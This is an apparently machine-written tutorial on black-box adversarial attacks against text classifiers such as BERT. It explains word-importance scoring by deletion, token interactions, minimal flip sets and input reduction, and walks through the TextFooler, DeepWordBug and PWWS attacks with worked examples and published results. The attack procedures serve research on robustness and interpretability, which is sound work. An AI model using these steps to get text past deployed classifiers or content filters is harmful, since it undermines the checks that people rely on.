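# Locating the input tokens that drive a language model's prediction through black-box adversarial search

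## Token influence, black-box queries and additive effects

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative, a topic classifier sorts news items into categories such as sport or business, and an entailment classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most current classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and the GPT models. A transformer computes its label from millions of learned numbers, and it is hard to tell from those numbers which words of a review made the label "positive".

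An adversarial attack exploits those words. The attacker makes small edits to a text, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, until the classifier mislabels a text that a human reader would still label correctly. A few edits can be enough if they change the words that most influence the prediction, so the attacker has to find these words, often using only the classifier's outputs. Search methods differ in how many inputs they send to the classifier and in how well the words they find explain its behaviour. The second depends on whether the effects of separate words are additive.

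### Tokens, probabilities and log odds

A transformer processes text as tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of 30,522 entries in BERT's case. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. Attacks mostly change whole words, but many explanation methods score tokens, and converting between the two requires choosing a method. For example, one influence measure in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) averages over the pieces of a word. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score each part of an input, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask every study to state its unit, because token scores and word scores are not directly comparable.

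The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities, which sum to 1. With two classes, the log odds express the same output in another way:

log odds = log( probability of one class / probability of the other )

The log odds equal the difference between the two logits, as Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. With natural logarithms, log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log odds of 3 to about 0.953 and log odds of 6 to about 0.998. Log odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

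### Score-based and label-only access

The target model is the classifier being attacked or explained. A query is one input sent to the target model and the output it returns. Someone with the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in each part of the input. A black-box searcher has neither. Under score-based access, each query returns the probability of every class, and under label-only access, it returns only the predicted class. The names for these settings vary. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, assume score-based access and mention that some earlier work calls it "grey-box", while *LBA* (2026), a label-only attack, uses the term "hard-label".

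Label-only access gives a searcher much less information than score-based access. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single tokens from the inputs of BERT classifiers, and accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on sentences from film reviews and 4.9 points on entailment pairs. Deleting about half of the tokens at once lowered it by 16.4 and 25.7 points. Deleting one token therefore seldom changes the predicted class. A searcher with score-based access still sees the probability move a little each time, but one with label-only access mostly gets the same label back and learns only that the deleted token was not decisive on its own.

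Research in this field measures the computation an attack needs by counting its queries to the model. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a stand-in for running time, and Ghosh and Rusert point out that attacking a single text can take hundreds, which is a burden for researchers without graphics processors. *LBA* defines the problem as finding the best altered text within a fixed number of queries.

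### The two-step attack

The usual attack first selects a word and then replaces it. In Ghosh and Rusert's version, the attacker finds the word the target model relies on most, looks up its synonyms in WordNet (a lexical database of English) and queries the model with each. If a synonym changes the predicted class, the attack ends. Otherwise the attacker keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of the original class and selects another word. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and its many relatives follow this pattern but differ in how they score words and filter replacements.

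Trying every combination of replacements is infeasible. Yoo and colleagues count (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text with W words and T substitutes for each word, which is more than 10^20 for a 20-word sentence with ten synonyms per word. Starting with the influential words also keeps the number of edits down. Jin and colleagues rank words for this reason, since fewer changes preserve more of the meaning.

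The selection step is useful even without an attack, since finding the words a prediction depends on is a standard problem in interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input and measure the effect. Each method is defined by how it removes a part, which output it measures, and how it summarises the results. The selection step of a typical attack fits this scheme. It deletes a word, measures the probability of the predicted class, and takes each word's separate effect as the summary.

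Access to a model's internals does not settle which words mattered most to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Jin and colleagues call selecting words trivial for an attacker who can inspect gradients. That may be true for an attack, which only needs some words that work. But a successful attack does not show which words mattered most either, because other words might have worked as well.

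### Leave-one-out scores and measures of success

The simplest selection method gives each word a leave-one-out score. If f(X) is the probability that the target model assigns to its predicted class for the text X, the score of a word w is

f(X) − f(X without w)

Suppose a classifier gives "a warm and funny film" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and 0.80 after "funny" is deleted. The score of "funny" is the difference, 0.15. Sorting the words by score gives a word importance ranking, and the attack goes through the words in that order. A text of n words needs n queries for the deletions and one for the original text. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset average 215 words, so the ranking typically takes more than 200 queries.

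Methods differ in how they remove the word w, and this affects its score. Some delete the word, others replace it with a placeholder for an unknown word, and others let a language model fill the gap. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT predicts the missing word "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. A method that fills the gap with BERT's predictions therefore puts "hot" back and gives it a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on the word. Pham and colleagues found that such scores stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights. In their tests, the more natural-looking replacements gave no better explanations than deletion.

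Attack papers report three main quantities. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted class the attack changes. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, compute it as the loss of accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so an attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 18% has a success rate of 80%. The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changes, so replacing three words in a 20-word review gives a rate of 15%. The query count is the number of queries per text. Belde and colleagues average it over successful attacks only, whereas Ghosh and Rusert also give the average over all attempts. Failed attacks tend to use more queries because they explore more of the text before stopping, so an average that leaves them out understates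 the number of queries a method uses in practice.

### Additive models and interactions

Leave-one-out scores would tell a searcher everything about the effects of deletion if the target model were additive. An additive model starts from a constant b and adds one separate contribution for each token:

f(X) = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ)

In an additive model, deleting a token lowers the output by that token's weight, and deleting several tokens lowers it by the sum of their weights. A searcher could therefore use n + 1 queries to predict the output for all 2ⁿ ways of deleting tokens from an n-token input. Anyone who predicts the effect of deletions from single-token scores is assuming that the model is additive.

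Language often violates the assumption, and "not good" is the stock example. Take a made-up classifier and let f be the log odds of "positive":

| Text | Log odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The film is not good | −3 |
| The film is good | 3 |
| The film is not | −1 |
| The film is | 0 |

Starting from "The film is", the word "good" adds 3 and the word "not" takes away 1, so together they ought to give 2. The actual value is −3. The interaction of two tokens i and j is this discrepancy, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not add up to:

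f(X) − f(X without i) − f(X without j) + f(X without both)

Here it is −3 − 3 − (−1) + 0 = −5. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, derive the expression the same way, by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint one.

The expression also equals the sum of the two leave-one-out scores minus the drop from deleting both words, which shows how single deletions mislead. The made-up classifier predicts "negative", with log odds of 3 in favour of that class. Deleting "not" lowers the log odds by 6 and deleting "good" lowers them by 2, but deleting both lowers them by only 3. The two scores add up to 8, which overstates the pair's joint effect because the effect of each word depends on the other.

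Words can also stand in for each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting either one may leave the prediction unchanged, and both words then score close to zero even though the prediction depends on them. Patel and colleagues describe a loan applicant with a low income and high debts, who would still be rejected if only one of those facts were different. For a function that measures support for the predicted class, a positive interaction indicates that two tokens complement each other, and a negative interaction indicates that they are redundant. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on computing such quantities, gives this interpretation for an index that averages the four-term difference over many contexts.

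Such interactions occur in trained classifiers. Patel and colleagues discuss a classifier that labels a review positive when it calls a film "not a bad movie". LIME, a widely used explanation method that gives each word one score, assigned strong negative influence to both "not" and "bad", yet the review becomes negative if either word is missing. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) compares two classifiers on a similar phrase, "not a bad". BERT combined the words and labelled the review correctly, while an older recurrent network missed the combination and got the label wrong. In a BERT review classifier that *Faith-Shap* (2022) examines, "only" and "good" each had a positive effect, but their joint effect was strongly negative. These individual examples do not show how common strong interactions are.

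Measuring interactions between words takes many queries. A 215-word review contains 23,005 pairs of words, and each pair requires its own query in addition to the single-word deletions. Testing groups of three or more words multiplies the number of queries again.

### Additivity depends on the scale

Whether two words interact also depends on the units used to measure the output. Suppose a review contains two positive words, each of which adds 3 to the log odds of "positive", and the rest of the text is neutral.

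| Words left in the text | Log odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.998 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

The model's log odds are 6 with both words present, 3 with either one deleted and 0 with both deleted. The model is exactly additive on this scale, and the interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. On the probability scale, deleting one word lowers the output by about 0.045, and deleting both lowers it by about 0.50. Adding the two leave-one-out scores gives a predicted probability of about 0.91 after both deletions, but the actual probability is 0.50. The interaction on this scale is about −0.41, all of it from converting log odds into probabilities, because the conversion curve flattens as it approaches 1.

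The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) apply the same four-term expression to the risk of lung cancer. The risk was 0.0011 for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. As a difference of risks, the interaction is positive, at 0.0299. As a ratio of risks, it is negative, because the two factors together multiply the risk by about 41, while the product of their separate multipliers is about 53. VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. In *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) describe a similar dependence on scale in psychology. Hearing a statement repeatedly makes people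 more likely to believe it. The gain in probability is usually largest for ambiguous statements, but the gain can be constant on an unbounded scale much like log odds.

The scale matters less to an attacker who only wants to rank words. Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so in a two-class problem leave-one-out scores on either scale put the words in the same order. Limited precision can still hide a word's effect. If five words each add 3 to the log odds, for a total of 15, deleting one lowers the probability by about 0.000006, which disappears if the target model's outputs are rounded to four decimals. Interactions and sums of scores do change with the scale, so Sarpong and Commey want studies to state whether they explain a logit or a probability.

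Changing the output scale cannot remove the interaction in "not good". Any conversion that keeps larger outputs larger also preserves the direction of each word's effect, and in the made-up classifier "good" raises the log odds when "not" is absent and lowers them when it is present. An additive model cannot represent this reversal because it gives "good" a single weight with one sign. Transformers have another source of interaction on the log-odds scale, because the softmax in their attention mechanism makes each token's attention weight depend on all the other tokens.

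## Finding the smallest set of words whose removal flips a decision

Deleting one word at a time misses words that can substitute for each other, such as "superb" and "brilliant" in the same review, but a search over groups of words can find them. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, defined this search as finding the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's label. They use "erasure" to mean removing any part of a text or of a network's internal values and observing the effect. They scored single words first and then looked for sets.

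### The erasure score

Let P be the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of a text, and let S = −log P. S is 0 when the model is certain of the correct label, and it grows as P falls. The importance of a word w is the relative change in S when w is erased, averaged over the test texts that contain it:

importance of w = average of (S without w − S) / S

Li and colleagues print the terms of the numerator in the opposite order, but they report positive scores for helpful words, which requires the order shown here. Unlike a leave-one-out score, this score uses the correct label, which the searcher must know, instead of the predicted one.

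Dividing by S makes the score very sensitive to the model's starting confidence. A word scores about 104 if erasing it lowers P from 0.999 to 0.9, but about 1.4 if erasing it lowers P from 0.6 to 0.3, although the second drop is much more likely to change the label. On sentences from film reviews, "masterpiece" scored 3.3 in a simple recurrent network and 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and uses gates to control what it retains. Li and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words. Some of the gap may instead come from the LSTM being more confident, which would shrink S.

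Some words have negative importance, meaning the model does better without them. In the bidirectional LSTM, "revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". "Skip" scored −0.83 in a positive review that advised readers to skip work to see the film. Li and colleagues sort such cases into patterns. A sentiment word may describe the plot instead of the film, its context may reverse its meaning ("the smartest bonehead comedy"), it may appear in an ironic or hypothetical remark, or it may belong to a concession. In each pattern, the model gives the word its usual sentiment and misses how the surrounding words affect it, so a list of words with negative importance can be used for error analysis.

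### The minimal flip set

For a text e with predicted label L(e), the minimal flip set is the smallest set of words D that solves

minimise |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e)

where |D| is the number of words in D and e − D is the text without them. A text of N words has 2^N − 1 non-empty sets of words, about 10^36 for a text of 120 words. Testing the small sets first helps only if the answer is very small. A 120-word text has 7,140 pairs of words, 280,840 triples and about 191 million sets of five.

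The problem is easy for an additive model with two classes. Deleting the k words with the largest weights lowers the output more than deleting any other k words, so a searcher can sort the words by weight and delete from the top until the label changes. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), SEDC, which Martens and Provost published in 2014, finds smallest sets for linear models this way. Sorting no longer guarantees a smallest set when words interact. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to keep a review positive, deleting only one of them barely changes the output, so both rank near the bottom.

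No known method finds the smallest flip set quickly for every neural network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest change of input features that flips a decision is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. The problem takes only polynomial time for a single-layer perceptron. These are worst-case results, so a particular review may still have a flip set that is easy to find.

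Martens and Provost do not require an explanation to be the smallest set of words that flips the label. According to *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), it only has to be irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of the set also flips the label. If deleting "dull" flips a review's label, and deleting "slow" and "long" together also flips it but deleting either alone does not, then both sets are irreducible but only the first is the smallest. Finding even an irreducible set is NP-hard for neural networks in general. The proof in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) builds a network that encodes a logical formula, so that finding any flipping set would show that the formula can be satisfied.

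### A learned search for the set

Li and colleagues approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A policy, which is a second model, goes through the text and gives each word a probability of deletion. It works from the target model's internal representation at that word, so the method needs more than score-based access. Each training step draws a pattern of deletions from these probabilities, runs the target model on the remaining words and computes a reward:

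reward = (1/|D| if the label changed, otherwise 0) − γ · Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

Here z_t is 1 if the policy deletes word t and 0 if it keeps it, and the sum is over neighbouring words within each sentence. Training makes a deletion pattern more likely if its reward is higher than a baseline, which another network estimates. The target model does not change during training.

The first term favours small sets, since a flip with two deletions earns 0.5 and a flip with ten earns 0.1. The second term penalises scattered deletions. Removing four adjacent words from the middle of a sentence switches z twice, from 0 to 1 and back, while removing three separate words switches it six times. If γ were 0.05, the four adjacent words would earn 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 and the three separate words 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03. The penalty yields readable phrases, but the policy is no longer optimised to find the smallest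 set.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared methods for finding the words whose removal most lowers a BERT classifier's confidence, allowing each about 1,000 passes through the model. It averaged the drop in confidence over removals of 5% to 50% of the tokens. The paper's own method starts from random sets of words and keeps any small change that improves the result. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about longer passages, this method lowered confidence by 72.8 points, against 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME, which scores tokens separately. On short entailment pairs it barely beat random search (87.95 against 87.36), so the more elaborate search helps mainly on longer texts.

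### The hotel-review experiment

Li and colleagues tested their policy on about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words. Reviewers had rated separate aspects of each hotel from 1 to 5, and the experiment used only the ratings for value, rooms, service and location. Ratings of different aspects are usually correlated, which makes it hard to tell whether a model relied on the right passage. So for each aspect, they chose the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others.

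Li and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict the ratings, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to weight words and sentences. They then trained a deletion policy for each. The memory network's label changed after fewer deletions, all of which concerned the aspect being rated, while the LSTM's policy sometimes deleted passages about other aspects or about the hotel as a whole. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model.

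The evidence for that is thin, consisting of a few example reviews with no average set sizes for either model. Each policy searches using its own target model's representations, so a large set may result from a poor search or from a model that relies on many words. Both classifiers were also weak. The LSTM predicted the exact rating in 29.8% to 51.4% of cases, depending on the aspect, and a linear classifier using word pairs beat it on all four aspects. With five classes, a change from 4 to 3 counts as a flip, although it barely changes the verdict.

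Li and colleagues distinguish their erasure method from adversarial examples in two ways. Adversarial examples look almost the same as real inputs and expose a model's flaws, so they are usually unsuited to explaining its decisions. Adversarial methods of the time also made continuous changes to input values, while erasure removes whole words. The second difference has shrunk because later attacks such as TextFooler also work word by word. The first still holds because an attack must preserve the text's meaning, while the words whose removal flips a decision may be the ones that carry that meaning. For example, a classifier is right to change its label when "not" is removed from "not good".

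### Input reduction

The opposite procedure removes the words that matter least. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, call it input reduction:

1. Compute the leave-one-out score of every word.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again and repeat, stopping before the prediction changes.

The remaining words are sufficient to keep the label, and the attack PivotAttack also looks for such sets. With queries alone, reducing a 20-word text to one word takes about 200 queries, and a 215-word review takes about 23,000. Feng and colleagues avoided making this many queries by estimating the scores from gradients, which picked the same words as actual deletion. They also used beam search, which keeps several candidate reductions at each step, to find shorter results.

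They reduced the questions in SQuAD (about a paragraph) and VQA (about an image), and the hypotheses in SNLI, an entailment dataset in which a model judges a hypothesis against a premise. None of the three models was a transformer. The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA, and the models' confidence hardly fell. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model answered "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.706 when only "dancing" remained, even though the premise says that the pair are dancing.

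For the human test, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers saw the originals and another saw the reduced versions. In a separate test, workers saw the original with two versions shortened to the same length, one by input reduction and one by removing random words, and said which shortened version they preferred.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced over random |
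|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

By construction, the models were 100% accurate on these examples before and after reduction. People usually could not answer correctly from the reduced text, and outside VQA they showed little preference between it and random words.

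Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about meaningless input. They also found that word importance scores shift sharply as the text gets shorter. In one question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A ranking made on the full text can therefore be out of date after the first deletion.

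The effect probably comes partly from the data. Feng and colleagues mention earlier work showing that models can learn SNLI from the hypotheses alone, so a single word may be a real statistical clue to the label. Consistent with this, a second model with a different architecture made the same prediction on reduced hypotheses 81.3% of the time. Fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about reduced texts raised the average length of the reduced hypotheses on SNLI only from 1.50 to 2.20 words and left accuracy unchanged.

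Large language models can also give equivalent output after much of the prompt is removed. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens prompts that contain worked examples for as long as the output stays equivalent, and removes 65.3% of the characters on average. More could be removed for models with about 70 billion parameters than for smaller ones.

### The objection that deleted texts are unnatural

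Flip sets and input reduction both rely on a model's output for out-of-distribution inputs, texts such as "movie bad" or "dancing" that rarely occur in its training data. When the model's confidence drops after a deletion, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual text that remains.

Hase and colleagues think this common version of the objection is too weak, because for one fixed model the deletion did cause the drop. Their own version is based on people's expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. Every explanation depends on the output for the mask token, which never occurred in training. That output reflects the random starting weights and training settings, so the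 explanation does too.

The objection is stronger for large sets of deletions than for single words. Pham and colleagues found that filling gaps with BERT's predictions did not improve leave-one-out scores. It did consistently improve LIME, which removes about half the tokens at a time, when they tested the explanations by retraining the classifier without the highlighted words. Agreement with human highlights did not improve.

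The choice of placeholder also matters. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or changed the attention mask so that the network ignored the tokens. Deleting the tokens lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, by up to 4.7 points more on film-review sentences.

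A more thorough remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points. It also made it harder to find words whose removal destroyed the model's confidence, which suggests that some of the apparent influence of words in ordinary classifiers comes from the strangeness of the shortened text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in half of each training batch, and used a statistical test to check that masked texts were no longer unusual for the model. They prefer this to retraining a classifier after each set of removals, because retraining takes more computation and measures a different model from the one in use.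 Both remedies require control over training, which a black-box searcher lacks.

A searcher without that control can fill the gaps with fluent text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to rewrite the masked words while keeping all the others. Some rewrites preserve the label and others aim to change it. On film-review sentences, the resulting scores ranked a word that human annotators had marked above an unmarked one 68% of the time, against 51% for standard LIME, which is about chance. The test covered only 150 texts across three tasks, and it measured agreement with people. That is a doubtful standard because, as Feng and colleagues' results show, a classifier may depend on words that mean nothing to a reader. A rewrite that aims for the other label also adds new evidence. If "great" replaces "terrible" and the label flips, deleting "terrible" alone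 might not have flipped it.

For language models that take instructions, a simpler approach is to mark where words were removed. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for irreducible sets of words in a prompt and replace them with underscores to show that something is missing. Their search masks each word individually, then tries larger groups, smallest first. In a test on the political leaning of the generated text, the sets averaged 1.12 words for one model and 1.04 for another. The sets are this small partly because the search starts with single words and stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. For entailment, the prompts in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) state that the sentence may contain redacted words.

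## Ranking words by deleting them one at a time: TextFooler and related attacks

Input reduction scores every remaining word again after each deletion, which takes about 23,000 queries for a 215-word review. Most word-level attacks avoid this by scoring the words once, on the unaltered text, and then changing them in order of their scores. TextFooler, the best-known example, needs score-based access, and its word score applies to texts that the target model classifies correctly.

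### TextFooler's importance score

Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the target model gives to the correct label Y of the text X. If the label stays the same when the word w is deleted, the importance of w is its leave-one-out score. If the deletion changes the label from Y to another label Z, Jin and colleagues add the gain in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

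With two classes, the probability of Z rises by exactly as much as the probability of Y falls, so the extra term doubles the score. The ranking of the words stays the same, because a deletion that flips the label pushes the probability of Y below 0.5, which is already a larger drop than any deletion that leaves the label unchanged can cause.

The extra term can change the order when there are more than two classes. Suppose a topic classifier gives a news item a probability of 0.60 for "business" and 0.25 for "world". Deleting one word lowers "business" to 0.40 and raises "world" to 0.45, which changes the label. Deleting another lowers "business" to 0.35, but no other class rises above 0.30, so the label stays the same. The leave-one-out scores are 0.20 and 0.25, which would rank the second word higher. The extra term raises the first word's score to 0.40, so it ranks higher instead.

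After sorting the words, TextFooler drops stop words (common function words such as "the" and "when") because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Its list also includes "none", so the attack may skip a word the prediction depends on.

### Choosing replacements

TextFooler starts with the highest-ranked word and goes through these steps:

1. Find up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours among word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
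2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and measure how close the new text is to the old one with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Discard candidates that fall below a threshold.
4. Query the target model with each text that is left.
5. If any of these texts changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers F_Y the most, provided that it lowers it at all, and repeat the steps with the next word in the ranking.

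The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label. Only step 4 uses queries. It tests candidates in the altered text, so each replacement depends on the earlier ones, but the order of the list stays fixed.

In the paper's prose, step 3 compares each new text with the original, but in its pseudocode, step 3 compares it with the latest altered version. Under the pseudocode, the meaning can drift, since each new text only has to stay close to the previous one.

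### A five-word review, step by step

The made-up classifier gives "a warm and funny film" a probability of 0.95 for "positive". One query returns this probability, and five more return the probabilities after deleting each of the five words in turn.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| warm | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| and | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| funny | 0.80 | 0.15 |
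| film | 0.94 | 0.01 |

TextFooler drops "a" and "and" as stop words, so the order is "funny", "warm", "film". Suppose "funny" has six neighbours in the embeddings: "amusing", "humorous", "comical", "hilarious", "laughable" and "joke". The part-of-speech filter removes "joke", which is a noun, and the sentence filter removes "laughable". The attack queries the other four and gets 0.93 for "amusing", 0.90 for "humorous", 0.78 for "comical" and 0.97 for "hilarious". None changes the label, so the attack keeps "comical", which gives the lowest probability.

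The next word is "warm". Three candidates remain after filtering, and the attack tests each in "a … and comical film". The probability of the original label is 0.51 with "heated", 0.28 with "lukewarm" and 0.26 with "tepid", so the last two change the label to "negative". If the sentence encoder rates the "lukewarm" version as closer to the original than the "tepid" one, the attack returns "a lukewarm and comical film" without trying to replace "film".

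The attack uses 1 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 13 queries, six for the ranking and seven for the replacements, and the perturbation rate is 40%. The example also shows a weakness of the attack, since a lukewarm film is worse than a warm one and the classifier's label for the new review is arguably correct.

### Results on BERT in 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for the 110-million-parameter base version of BERT. These older figures do not measure how well current classifiers withstand the attack.

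| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perturbation rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News (news articles) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
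| SNLI (entailment) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI, matched (entailment) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Ranking a 215-word review takes 216 queries, about a fifth of the 1,134 that TextFooler used on IMDB. The rest went to testing replacements.

These success rates depend heavily on how strict the filters are. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. In one example, the attack turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". For half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

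Jin and colleagues had reported better ratings, averaging 0.91 out of 1 for similarity on film-review sentences. Their judges rated whether the two texts were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters and added a grammar check. The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The word ranking method stayed the same, so a low success rate need not mean that an attack picked the wrong words. It may have found the right words but no acceptable substitutes for them.

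### Other ways of scoring a word

DeepWordBug, an earlier attack by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspells the chosen words so that the target model no longer recognises them. Its simplest score replaces a word with the placeholder for unknown words and measures the drop in the output. Two others use the parts of the text before and after the word:

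prefix score of word i = F(w₁ … wᵢ) − F(w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

suffix score of word i = F(wᵢ … wₙ) − F(wᵢ₊₁ … wₙ)

A fourth score is the prefix score plus a constant times the suffix score. Gao and colleagues designed the prefix score for recurrent networks, which read a text in order. Such a network can produce all the prefix outputs in one pass, but a searcher who sees only final outputs needs a separate query for each prefix. Computing both scores takes 2n queries for a text of n words, compared with n + 1 for leave-one-out scores.

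Prefix scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the whole text and for an empty one, because the terms in between cancel. The same holds for suffix scores, but usually not for leave-one-out scores. In the made-up classifier with log odds of −3 for "The film is not good", the prefix score of "not" is −1 and that of "good" is −2. If the first three words have no effect, the suffix score of "good" is 3 and that of "not" is −6. Both pairs add up to −3, but the whole interaction of −5 is included in the later word's score with prefixes and in the earlier word's score with suffixes.

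Gao and colleagues compared the scores on eight datasets, allowing each attack the same number of character edits. Attacks on a recurrent network reduced its accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value with suffix scores, 63% with the placeholder, 44% with prefix scores and 7% with randomly chosen words. Against a convolutional network that read single characters, the placeholder score did best at 49%, while prefix scores and random choice both reached 11%. Neither the convolutional network nor BERT processes text from left to right, so the reason for using prefix scores does not apply to them.

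PWWS, short for "probability weighted word saliency", also considers how well a word can be replaced. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first measure the saliency S of each word, which is the drop in the correct label's probability when the unknown-word placeholder replaces it. They then try all its WordNet synonyms in the original text and record the largest drop, ΔP. For names of people, places and organisations, they also try a name of the same type that is common in texts from other classes. The score is

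H(w) = softmax(S)_w · ΔP(w)

where the softmax turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights are nearly equal in practice. Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, so one weight can be at most e ≈ 2.72 times another, while ΔP can differ by any factor. The effect of the best substitute therefore tends to decide the order.

Suppose that in the five-word review the placeholder has the same effect as deletion and the substitutes are the same as before. Replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers the probability by 0.17, and replacing "warm" with "tepid" lowers it by 0.30. Multiplying these drops by the weights, 0.22 for "funny" and 0.20 for "warm", gives scores of about 0.04 and 0.06. PWWS would therefore start with "warm", although deleting "funny" has twice the effect of deleting "warm". It also has to test every substitute of every word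 before its first edit.

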